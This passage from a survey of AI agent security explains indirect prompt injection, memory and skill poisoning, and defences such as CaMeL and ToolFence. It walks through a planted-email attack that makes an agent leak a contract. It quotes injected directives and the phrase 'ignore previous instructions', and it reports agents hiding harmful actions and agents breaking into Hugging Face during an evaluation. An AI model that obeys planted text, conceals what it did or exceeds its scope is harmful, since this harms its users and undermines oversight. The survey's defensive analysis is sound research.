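The research on promotion treats pushing an item down as a variant of the same problem, since an attacker can do it by filling the list with other items. On social networks, attackers can also target an account directly. In March and April 2023, groups of Twitter accounts coordinated to unfollow, mute, block and report particular accounts, and Twitter's recommendation algorithm lowered the targets' reputation scores in response.

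NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists this attack as CVE-2023-29218, a number in the public catalogue of security flaws. The entry describes the effect as a denial of service and confirms that attackers have exploited the flaw. NIST rated the attack as easy to carry out, with no privileges required and a high impact on availability. Only people with accounts can block or report, so the rating in effect assumes that anyone can get an account.

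In June 2023, the database marked the entry as disputed. Twitter had replied that letting users' blocks and reports affect the ranking was "a conscious design decision" and not a vulnerability. The entry omits how many accounts took part and how far the scores fell. It is still better evidence of a real attack than any of the experiments above, because the attack happened on a live platform.

Twitter and the people who reported the flaw seem to agree on how the algorithm works, but they disagree about whether coordinated users count as attackers. In its reply, Twitter treats each block as a user's honest opinion, which places all account holders inside the trust boundary and makes the falling scores the intended result. The people who reported the flaw consider a coordinated group an attacker and the lost reputation the harm.

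Twitter had a good reason to count negative signals. If blocks and reports had no effect, spammers and harassers would keep their reach however many people objected. But 500 accounts acting on one person's orders can produce exactly the same blocks as 500 people who independently dislike an account, and no algorithm can tell the two groups apart from the blocks alone. The platform needs other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened or whether they act together on other targets.

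Even with that evidence, it is still unclear what should count as an attack. A thousand fake accounts under one person's control clearly qualify. It is harder to classify a thousand real people who answer a public call to block somebody, because each of them does want to block that person. Whoever writes a threat model has to decide whether attackers include only people who control many accounts or also people who can persuade many others to act.

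After that decision, the platform can make a testable claim. It might say that nobody who controls up to 1,000 accounts can lower another account's reputation score by more than 5% (these numbers are invented). Calling the effect a design decision neither supports nor contradicts such a claim, because an algorithm can work as its designers intended and still let a small group silence someone.

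## How attackers reach agents that call tools

Attacking a recommender takes accounts, often many of them. Attacking the email agent may take a single message.

### One planted email, step by step

Suppose that the user runs a small publishing house and a competitor wants to know what it pays its printer.

1. On Monday, the competitor sends an email under an invented name. It offers paper samples and mentions printing contracts, so that a search for "contract" will find it. At the bottom, in white letters on a white background, it adds that the archive needs a copy of the current contract whenever somebody asks about it, and gives an address.
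2. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to find the printing contract and answer a colleague's question about it.
3. The agent calls its search tool, which returns the contract, the colleague's question and the competitor's email.
4. The program that runs the agent adds all of this to the context, the text that the model reads before each step.
5. The model writes a call to the mail tool, with the contract attached and the competitor's address as the recipient. The program carries it out with the user's permissions.
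6. The agent answers the colleague and tells the user that the job is done.

The competitor did nothing after Monday and never logged in to anything. The leak harms the user and the printer, whose prices are in the contract. On the mail server, the message looks like any other that the user sends.

The attack depends on step 4, where the user's request and the planted text become parts of one input. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, explain that special markers show where the request ends and a tool's output begins, but the model processes both in the same way. Because its architecture doesn't separate them, the model has to learn which parts to obey.

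In a small real example from Hofer and colleagues, a user asked an agent who else was invited to a networking event. The calendar entry contained a planted "high-priority directive", supposedly from an administrator, to drop the lookup and email a greeting to an outside address. The agent, which ran on the small open model Qwen3-4B, agreed to send the email.

The competitor's plan can fail at several points:

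$$\Pr[\text{leak}] = \Pr[\text{read}] \times \Pr[\text{follows} \mid \text{read}] \times \Pr[\text{call works} \mid \text{follows}].$$

Most published success rates leave out the chance that the agent reads the planted text, because researchers put it where the agent is bound to read it. If the agent opens the competitor's email in one task out of five, follows the planted text one time in 20 when it does, and then always makes a working call, the chance of a leak is 1% per task, but the benchmark figure would be 5%.

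Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack may work without any direct input from the user. For example, an agent that sorts new mail every morning would read a malicious message from a competitor without being asked to.

### How this differs from a jailbreak

The threat models for jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection differ in almost every part. In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer has prohibited. In indirect prompt injection, the user is harmless and often the victim.

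Unlike a jailbreaker, who writes the whole prompt, reads the answer and can immediately try again, the competitor writes only one of the texts that the model reads and sees no reply unless the attack works. An operator can ban a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but banning the publisher would punish the victim of the attack.

Jailbreakers and injection attackers also have different goals. A jailbreaker wants prohibited text, which a model can learn to recognise. An injection attacker may want the agent to forward a contract, an everyday request that is harmful here only because the user didn't make it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't necessarily stop it from forwarding the contract. However, Hofer and colleagues point out that an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right arguments, which is harder than getting a model to write a certain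 kind of text. Neither kind of attacker is a special case of the other, so a low jailbreak rate isn't evidence that an agent resists injections.

### Who can write where

Email is only one way for an attacker to reach an agent. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of place where an attacker might plant text: skills, tool descriptions, tool results, memory, existing files and new files that the attacker creates. The table arranges these by who can write to each.

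| Place | Who can write there | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | anyone who knows the address | the agent opens the message during a task |
| Web pages | the site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment or buy an advertisement there | the agent visits the page |
| Files | people with editing rights, and anyone whose attachment or download the user keeps | the agent opens the file |
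| Memory | the user and the agent | the agent saves the attacker's text and later reads it again |
| Tool descriptions | the tool's developer, or someone who takes over the developer's account | the user connects the tool |
| Skills | the skill's publisher, which on an open registry can be anyone | the user or the agent installs the skill |

A tool description is the text that explains to the model what a tool does and when to call it. An attacker who can change the description may also be able to change the tool's code, and malicious code can do harm without misleading the model.

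An attacker with write access may be able to add content but not change what is already there. The competitor can send the publisher a new email but can't alter one from the printer. On a public software project, a stranger can usually propose a change and describe it in any words, but can't edit the existing files. A threat model in which the attacker controls the inbox therefore allows much more than one in which the attacker can only send messages to it.

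Attackers hide injected text on web pages because the user may be looking at the same page. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), they shrink the text to a single pixel, make it almost transparent, or put it in comments and metadata that browsers don't display.

### Planting text that the agent keeps

Outsiders can't write to an agent's memory directly, so they have to get the agent to write to it for them. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep files containing standing instructions, long-term memory, a user profile and a description of the assistant's character. The assistant rereads these files in later sessions, so text planted once can affect many tasks.

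They tested the two stages of the attack separately. In "inject" cases, the agent encounters planted text in an email, page or file, and the attack succeeds if the agent copies the text into one of its own files or installs a malicious skill. In "trigger" cases, the text is already in place, and the attack succeeds if it leads the agent to take a harmful action during an ordinary task.

The table gives the success rates on OpenClaw for three of the places, averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column is the product of the two stages' success rates.

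| Place | Inject | Trigger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character description | 71% | 57% | 40% |
| Standing instructions | 66% | 78% | 51% |
| Skills | 38% | 54% | 21% |

The character description is the easiest of these to poison, but agents are more likely to obey the standing instructions, so those are the better target for an attacker. Skills are harder to plant because the agent has to find the package, perhaps download it, and install it. The products in the last column are rough because the two stages used different cases. They also don't account for the new chance an attack gets in every session if it stays in a file.

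All these rates are high partly because Li and colleagues generated 1,500 candidate cases and kept those that worked on a trial agent, OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before this selection, the success rates were 20.1% for inject cases and 46.1% for trigger cases.

An attack's success also depends on the program around the model. When all three programs ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, injection attacks succeeded 62% of the time on OpenClaw, 26.7% on Claude Code and 6% on SeClaw, an assistant designed for security. SeClaw also finished fewer of the users' tasks (50%, against 76% for OpenClaw), so some of its resistance may come from doing less.

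### Access to the model and knowledge of the task

An attacker may know that a publisher has a printing contract without knowing what a user will ask the publisher's agent. In a June 2026 study, Hofer and colleagues separate knowledge of the task from access to the model. Their attackers either have the model's weights or can only query it. With either kind of access, an attacker may know the exact task and its surroundings, such as file names, or may have to write one text that works for many tasks. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume that every attacker knows the agent's prompt templates and tools.

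The attackers with access to the weights used GCG, a gradient method that surrounds the instruction with 30 optimised tokens that look like noise to a person. The attackers without access used TAP, in which a language model (here GPT-5) writes readable attacks and revises the most promising ones based on the agent's responses. Hofer and colleagues tested both methods on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo. They ran each search four times and tried each resulting text six times. The table shows the share of these trials that succeeded.

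| What the attacker knows | Qwen3-4B, weights (GCG) | Qwen3-4B, queries only (TAP) | GPT-5, queries only (TAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact task | 23.0% | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| Only similar tasks | 24.1% | 45.2% | 4.7% |

An attacker with the weights can also run TAP, and one who knows the exact task can also use a text written for many tasks, so the table does not show that weights are a handicap or that knowing the task is useless. Both comparisons in the table show what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. The study is more a comparison of two search methods than of two levels of access. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, choosing replacement tokens at random did about as well as following the gradient, so the weights gave GCG little help.

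Knowing the user's exact task matters less to an attacker than having a rough idea of the user's work. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in 30% of the 80 combinations when the text was written for many tasks, and in only about 14% when each text was tailored to one. The researchers optimised the general texts on 18 combinations from office work, banking and team chat, and kept travel bookings for the final test. The texts worked almost as well on travel as on the rest against Qwen3-4B, but never worked on travel against GPT-5.

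An attacker who doesn't know the task also needs a better model to write the attacks. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 44.6% to 36.6% for tailored texts, but from 45.2% to 10.7% for general ones. A general search took about 2.4 hours, four times as long as a tailored one, but it has to run only once. Tailoring texts to 80 combinations takes about 48 hours.

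Attackers faced a serious obstacle when they had neither the target's weights nor any way to query it. Texts that GCG had optimised on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the researchers had picked texts that worked on Qwen3-4B. They didn't report the same test for TAP's readable texts, which may transfer better.

### Whether the assumed attacker could exist

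Some researchers complain that benchmarks give attackers powers that no outsider has. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, object to earlier work in which the attacker can change the agent's whole environment, including the printer's emails and the user's calendar. Li and colleagues object to attackers who can type into the user's chat window, since an agent has little reason to refuse a change that its user seems to want.

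In other tests, the attacker has private knowledge. One successful attack that Hofer and colleagues print tells the agent to delete the file with ID 13, a number an outsider is unlikely to know. But the attacker may not need the number, because the agent can look it up. The planted text could specify the newest contract instead. Hofer and colleagues observe that the details an attack needs are usually in the agent's context already.

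Li and colleagues set rules for the model that generates their test cases:

- The attacker knows only public facts and what the place they write in would show them. An order number counts as known only if that place displays it.
- The planted text appears where an outsider could put it, such as an advertisement, a comment, an uploaded file or the attacker's own email. If it appears on a trusted site, the case must explain how the attacker broke in.
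- The user's task is an ordinary request, and the attack relies only on tools and permissions that the agent has.
- The text names the file, address or command that the agent should use, and that thing exists.
- The text reads naturally and doesn't announce that it is an attack.

Most of these rules exclude attackers who couldn't exist, but the requirement of natural wording excludes some real ones, because web pages in 2026 contained many crude commands to ignore previous instructions. This requirement makes the tests harder to pass but narrows the range of attackers they cover. The trigger cases also start from a position that no outsider can reach in one step, so their success rates have to be combined with the success rates for planting the text.

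The risk that an attack demonstrates can depend on who is able to write the text the agent reads. In one attack by Liu and colleagues, an agent at a shop was supposed to issue two refunds. The response to the first contained a false note saying that an earlier refund to another customer had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, believed the note and paid out another $3,612.59. Liu and colleagues assume that the tools can be trusted but that an attacker may have altered a record that a tool returns. Any customer might try this attack if customers can add notes that appear in such records. But if only the payment company can write there, the attacker has to break into that company first, and may then have easier ways to steal money.

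Liu and colleagues confirmed 479 attacks of this kind on Claude Code and Codex. They kept only attacks that worked, so the collection shows which attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

Wang and colleagues accept the usual reply to complaints about realism, which is that generous assumptions about what an attacker can do are useful for testing defences. A defence that holds against an attacker who can rewrite everything also holds against one who can only send email. With these assumptions, testers also don't have to guess which places outsiders will be able to reach next year.

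A defence that fails against an unrealistically powerful attacker may still stop a real one. For example, an email agent might send files only to people in the user's address book. An attacker who can rewrite the whole environment can defeat this rule every time by adding a name to the address book. A competitor who can't edit the address book can't do this, so the rule may be a good one. A tester who wants to reject a defence, or to claim that an agent is dangerous to use, therefore needs to test against an attacker who could exist. A benchmark that lets the attacker put text anywhere, but fixes the wording with a single template, doesn't cover a stranger who chooses the words.

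### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran it with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of their about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

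Each scenario contains a conversation in which an agent has just received outside content, with a gap that the participant fills with text. In one, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. The gap is in a marketing email, and the participant has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Participants saw the conversation and knew exactly what they had to make the agent do. After each attempt they saw the agent's response, and they could then submit the attack for judging.

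The agent also had to hide the attack. A program checked whether it had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer revealed the attack. In the deadline scenario, the agent had to leave the message out of its summary without comment. Dziemian and colleagues required this concealment because users mostly read only the final answer, even if a log of every tool call is available. Seven of the 41 scenarios checked only the action, so a success there doesn't show that the agent hid anything.

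Excluding four scenarios from a trial round, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its answer, and the concealment requirement lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and was judged to have concealed it in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 was judged to have concealed it in 24% of cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its success rate. The success rate therefore understates the risk to the publisher, because a contract that has reached a competitor stays leaked even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

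### What a rate of 0.5% per attempt implies

The 0.5% rate averages over everything the participants tried, including beginners' guesses and early drafts, so it doesn't mean that 0.5% of malicious emails would succeed against an agent in use. A security claim concerns the best attack. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% therefore mostly reflects how hard it was to find an attack on Opus 4.5, which took about 200 attempts per success. An attacker who can practise in private has to do that search only once and can then reuse the attack.

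Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An operator whose Opus 4.5 agent does only one job needs to know whether that job resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the vulnerability of an agent that responds once, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the exact tool call. The attackers in their study would do no better with less information, but a more skilled attacker could exceed these rates, as could one whose text keeps influencing the agent over several turns.

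Even at a success rate of 0.5%, 500 attacks a day would succeed if 100,000 people each received one hostile message a day. The number of messages is hypothetical, and the competition provides no way to estimate the real number.

The results are better evidence of how the models compare. The site hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers didn't clearly affect the success rate. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there is no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

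The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that fool weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one. One participant used a template to tell models that they were in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It hardly needed tailoring to the task, which agrees with what Hofer and colleagues found for general texts.

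All 13 models date from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues also reran the attacks on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, where 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That suggests progress, although nobody had written these attacks against Gemini 3 Pro. Li and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.4 on 30 cases of ordinary injection within one session. The attacks succeeded in seven, although the 30 cases had also passed the selection on a trial agent. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and current models, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for known attacks.

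### Injections found on real websites

Competitions can't show whether anyone attacks agents in practice. In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence team published the results of a search for prompt injections on public websites. According to @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026), the team used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, mostly from blogs, forums and other static sites, and contains hardly any social media. SecurityWeek adds that the team looked for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms.

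Many of the texts found were not really attacks. Some told AI assistants to talk like a bird, and others asked them to add context to a summary, recommend the site's owner over competitors, or stay away from the site. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Whether a request to stay away counts as an attack depends on whose wishes the agent should respect, so the total number of "injections" does not show how many attackers there were.

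A few pages contained commands meant to steal data such as passwords, or to delete the files on the user's computer. Google's team thought most of these were experiments or pranks. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, they considered one command to delete everything "unlikely to succeed" and did not find the more advanced methods from recent research in significant numbers. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but without the number of cases, that percentage doesn't show how large the problem is.

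The security company Forcepoint published findings in the same week, some of which look more like crime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a page with complete instructions for paying $5,000 through PayPal, which could work only on an agent that can make payments. Help Net Security reports that several sites shared the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. However, neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that another company, Zscaler, had found hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

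These detections show that somebody planted an instruction where an agent might read it, which is the first step in the attack the publisher describes. They don't show that an agent obeyed or that anybody lost money. Evidence of harm would have to come from other sources, such as payment records or the agents' own logs. Li and colleagues do report harm from skills. They write that malicious packages on ClawHub, a public registry, disguised credential theft as routine setup and led to significant leaks, but they don't say how many victims there were.

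The searches were also more likely to find crude attacks. Forcepoint looked for phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", and Google's team started from known patterns, so both could miss text that reads like part of the page. Neither company could search private inboxes. An email that a competitor sends to one publisher never appears in a web archive, so the lack of sophisticated attacks on public pages is weak evidence about targeted attacks.

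## Security claims that assume the model will be fooled

The publisher's contract leaked because a program ran the call that the model wrote. Training and filters are meant to stop the model from writing such a call, but adaptive attackers have broken most of the defences of this kind that they have targeted. An operator can instead assume that an attacker will fool the model, and limit what a fooled model can do. The operator then doesn't have to claim that the model resists injection, only that a model that follows an injection can't send the contract to a stranger.

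### Placing the model outside the trust boundary

The chance of a leak had three factors: the agent reads the planted text, follows it, and writes a call that works. The operator now sets the first two to 1 and works only on the third. The model can propose any call, but ordinary code decides which calls run. For a harm $H$, the claim is

$$\text{for every call } c \text{ that would cause } H:\quad \text{the code refuses } c.$$

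This claim assumes an attacker who controls everything the model writes. An attacker who can only plant text in the model's input is weaker, however persuasive the text, so the claim covers them too. This assumption also makes testing easier, because a tester can write the forbidden call by hand and see whether it runs, without finding wording that persuades the model.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) points out that it also doesn't matter why the model proposed the call. Code that blocks payments to unknown accounts blocks them whether the model read a planted email or has a backdoor in its weights. Threat models for agents usually assume an outside attacker, but in some 2026 incidents, agents exceeded their scope without one. In one case, which METR investigated in August, OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

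### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. A set of University of Texas lecture slides with the same title explains what went wrong. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to. A user who named the billing file as the debugging file got the compiler to overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there.

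The email agent is in the same position as the compiler. The mail server confirms that the agent may send mail in the user's name, but nothing checks whether the user wanted this message to go to this address. The competitor is not allowed to send mail as the publisher, but supplies the address, just as the Tymshare user supplied the file name.

One remedy is to tie each permission to the request it serves. The compiler would write debugging output using only the user's permissions, so the user could not overwrite the billing file by naming it as the output file. In security engineering, a capability is a permission attached to a particular resource. Several agent designs use this idea, although they define the word differently.

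### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates the user's request from everything the agent reads while carrying it out. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another handles untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs.
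2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a name or a summary, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
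5. Before each call, a policy looks at the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. Policies are small Python functions.

For the publisher's request, the planning model might write this program:

```
found = search("printing contract")
reply = quarantined_model("Answer the colleague's question", found)
send_mail(to=colleague, body=reply)
```

The competitor's email is in `found`. It can mislead the quarantined model, but it can't add a second `send_mail` call or attach the contract, because the program has already been written and the planning model won't read the email.

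But separating the models doesn't fully protect the data. Suppose the user didn't give the colleague's address, so the program asks the quarantined model to find it in the search results. The planted text could then make that model return the competitor's address, and the program would run as planned but send the reply to the competitor. The tags are there to prevent this. The reply depends on the contract, which only the publisher's staff may read, so a policy that compares recipients with permitted readers denies the call.

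CaMeL's claim therefore has two parts. Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, though it may influence which of the planned branches the program takes. The system also blocks any call whose arguments the policy forbids, so this protection depends on how good the policy is.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a main agent passes work to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. They configured no policies, so they tested only the first part of the claim. The attacks were also weak, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence.

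CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports a similar loss on AgentDojo with no attacks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks that Qwen3-max completed from 66.3% to 43.1% and raised the average time per task from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds.

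*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as "comparable" to that of an undefended agent, which is hard to reconcile with these measurements. Li, Cao and Xiao had a reason to emphasise the loss because they were presenting a competing design. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which one of CaMeL's designers co-wrote, found a loss of about the same size.

Much of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add the exact output format to every tool description. The design suits tasks with predictable steps, but it does badly when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from another benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks.

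### Access to a tool does not authorise a call

An easier precaution is to give the agent only the tools it needs. A refund agent, for example, gets the refund tool and can't delete files. But the model still chooses the amount and the account for each refund, so an attacker who controls the model can choose them too.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three widely used frameworks for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. They may check that an account number is text of the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that changed the payout account to the attacker's. Developers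 have to add the policy check themselves, and may not realise that it is missing.

The audit comes with a control called ScopeGate, which places five conditions on the model's tool calls. The tool must be on a list, restricted arguments must have approved values, and payments must stay under a ceiling. Calls with side effects need a key that prevents accidental repeats, and ScopeGate refuses any call that doesn't pass every check. In tests, it blocked the payout call and 48 handwritten attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that attacked it for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 25%. These results all come from one researcher's tests of his own system.

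An operator can list approved payout accounts in advance, but a general assistant pays bills and answers people that nobody listed. ToolFence tries to derive the permitted values from each request. Before the agent starts, a separate model writes a set of permissions based only on the request and reviewed tool definitions. Each permission requires every sensitive argument to be either an exact value from the request or a value from a named field in a particular tool's output. It also states when in the task, and how many times, the agent may make the call.

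Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. The permission covers one payment, to the account in that bill. If text in another email causes the model to use a different account, the tool and the amount are unchanged, but the account number comes from the wrong source. Ordinary code checks the payment against the permission and blocks the payment because the source doesn't match.

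Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence and CaMeL on four benchmarks. The table shows their results with Qwen3-max. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | tool results | 21.2%, 66.3% | 0.0%, 43.1% | 0.0%, 64.3% |
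| ASB | tool results and memory | 40.2%, 71.5% | 10.4%, 45.3% | 4.2%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox | tool descriptions | 38.1%, 67.2% | 12.3%, 44.4% | 6.1%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | many records, over a long task | 76.3%, 62.4% | 35.2%, 40.1% | 29.4%, 61.1% |

ToolFence reduced task completion and slowed the agent much less than CaMeL did. It took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent on a sample of AgentDojo tasks. Both designs stopped every attack on AgentDojo but failed against many on AgentLAB, where instructions spread over several records make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task. The MCPTox figures illustrate why it matters which inputs a design treats as trusted. CaMeL's planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so CaMeL's security claim does not cover an attacker who writes them.

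A further experiment shows how little a list of tools achieves. The researchers collected 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones, then added the checks one at a time:

| What the check covers | Unauthorised calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool only | 89% |
| and the source of each value | 81% |
| and the stage of the task | 41% |
| and the number of uses | 2% |

Every version allowed all the legitimate calls. The sizes of the last two drops mean little, because the researchers themselves had added the calls made at the wrong stage and the calls relying on permissions that had already been used up. A separate test gives a better idea of what the argument check contributes. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing it raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%.

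ToolFence's security claim still depends on a model's judgement for some calls. If the agent needs a call that the initial permissions don't cover, another model reviews the proposal and can approve it. Without this step, the share of tasks completed under attack in the same test fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. But Li, Cao and Xiao report that the reviewer may approve permissions that are too broad.

### What the policy has to get right

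All these designs assume a correct policy, but the right decision on a call can depend on what happened before it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gives the example of network access, which is fine for checking the weather but risky after the agent has read private files. The paper's complete policy was correct on all 20 test scenarios, but it did substantially worse without the rules about combinations of calls.

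CaMeL's tags can handle the private files because data from them stays marked, but they are less suited to rules about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues use the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer only after someone approves the action. CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so it might detect the missing approval only at the end of a long investigation. Their extension converts the program into a diagram of its possible steps and checks every path before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and can revise the program.

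Security also depends on who writes the policy. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of it may come from a model, since an injection that corrupts the tool call could also corrupt the policy. ToolFence does use a model to write policy, but shows it only trusted text. This keeps planted instructions out but doesn't help if the model misreads the request or has a backdoor.

### Tools that change after approval

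A check on calls also assumes that a tool does only what the call says. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by releasing updates containing malicious code for harmless tools that an agent's user had already approved. Each tool kept the same name, description and inputs and still returned the right result, but while running, it also disclosed credentials, changed files or used other services without permission.

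The attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on seven programs for running agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and the agents still completed 95.9% of their tasks. Permissions that users had given the old version of a tool carried over to the new one. The success rate is high because the attacker's code runs whenever the agent uses the updated tool. The rate doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to gain control of a tool, which may take patience. In the XZ Utils case, a maintainer of a widely used Linux compression library spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor.

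Neither CaMeL's tags nor ToolFence's permissions would detect this, because the agent makes only the call the user wanted. An operator can refuse any update whose code has changed, but that also blocks security fixes. Reviewing the code helps only if the reviewer recognises the malicious part. ToolGuardian's best vetting method judged 88% of 16 tools correctly, and the method's other reported score implies that it let through two of the eight malicious tools. The operator can reduce the damage by giving each tool access to only the files and network addresses it needs. A malicious update to a tool that searches the publisher's files could still read them, but could not send them elsewhere.

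### When the request itself passes on authority

The user's request is the source of authority in these designs, so anyone who can influence it gains some of that authority. ToolFence's full set of checks allowed five unauthorised calls, all from one task in which the request listed the attacker's account as belonging to the user's new landlord. The check on the account number's source passed because the number was in the request.

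A user can also deliberately give a file authority over the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes a checklist for registering suppliers that contains a hidden comment telling the agent to email the suppliers' bank details to an outside address. If the user asked only whether each supplier is in the database, a check can refuse the email as unrelated. But if the user wrote, "Do everything on the checklist," knowing where an instruction came from can't separate the genuine steps from the planted one, because they all come from a file the user told the agent to obey.

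An agent shouldn't refuse all instructions from outside content, because ordinary tasks rely on them. For example, a website may email the user a login code and ask for it on the next page. If the operator lets the agent obey a shared file, the threat model has to treat everyone who can edit the file as a user. A narrower option is to let the agent follow the file's instructions only for a few harmless actions and require the user's approval for anything else.

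The same problem arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The main agent didn't obey the instruction, but it pasted the summary, with the instruction inside, into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the message as its user's request, and its planning model added the email to the plan.

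All the attacks that still worked against CaMeL in their benchmark followed this route. They also proved that this route exists in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents can carry out a broad enough range of requests. Their fix splits each message into trusted instructions and data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instructions. With this fix, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, and the share of completed tasks on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 points on average.

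### Harm without a forbidden call

Sequeira and colleagues exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells its user, such as a false summary or an answer containing a phishing link. Their defence inspects tool calls, which these attacks don't require.

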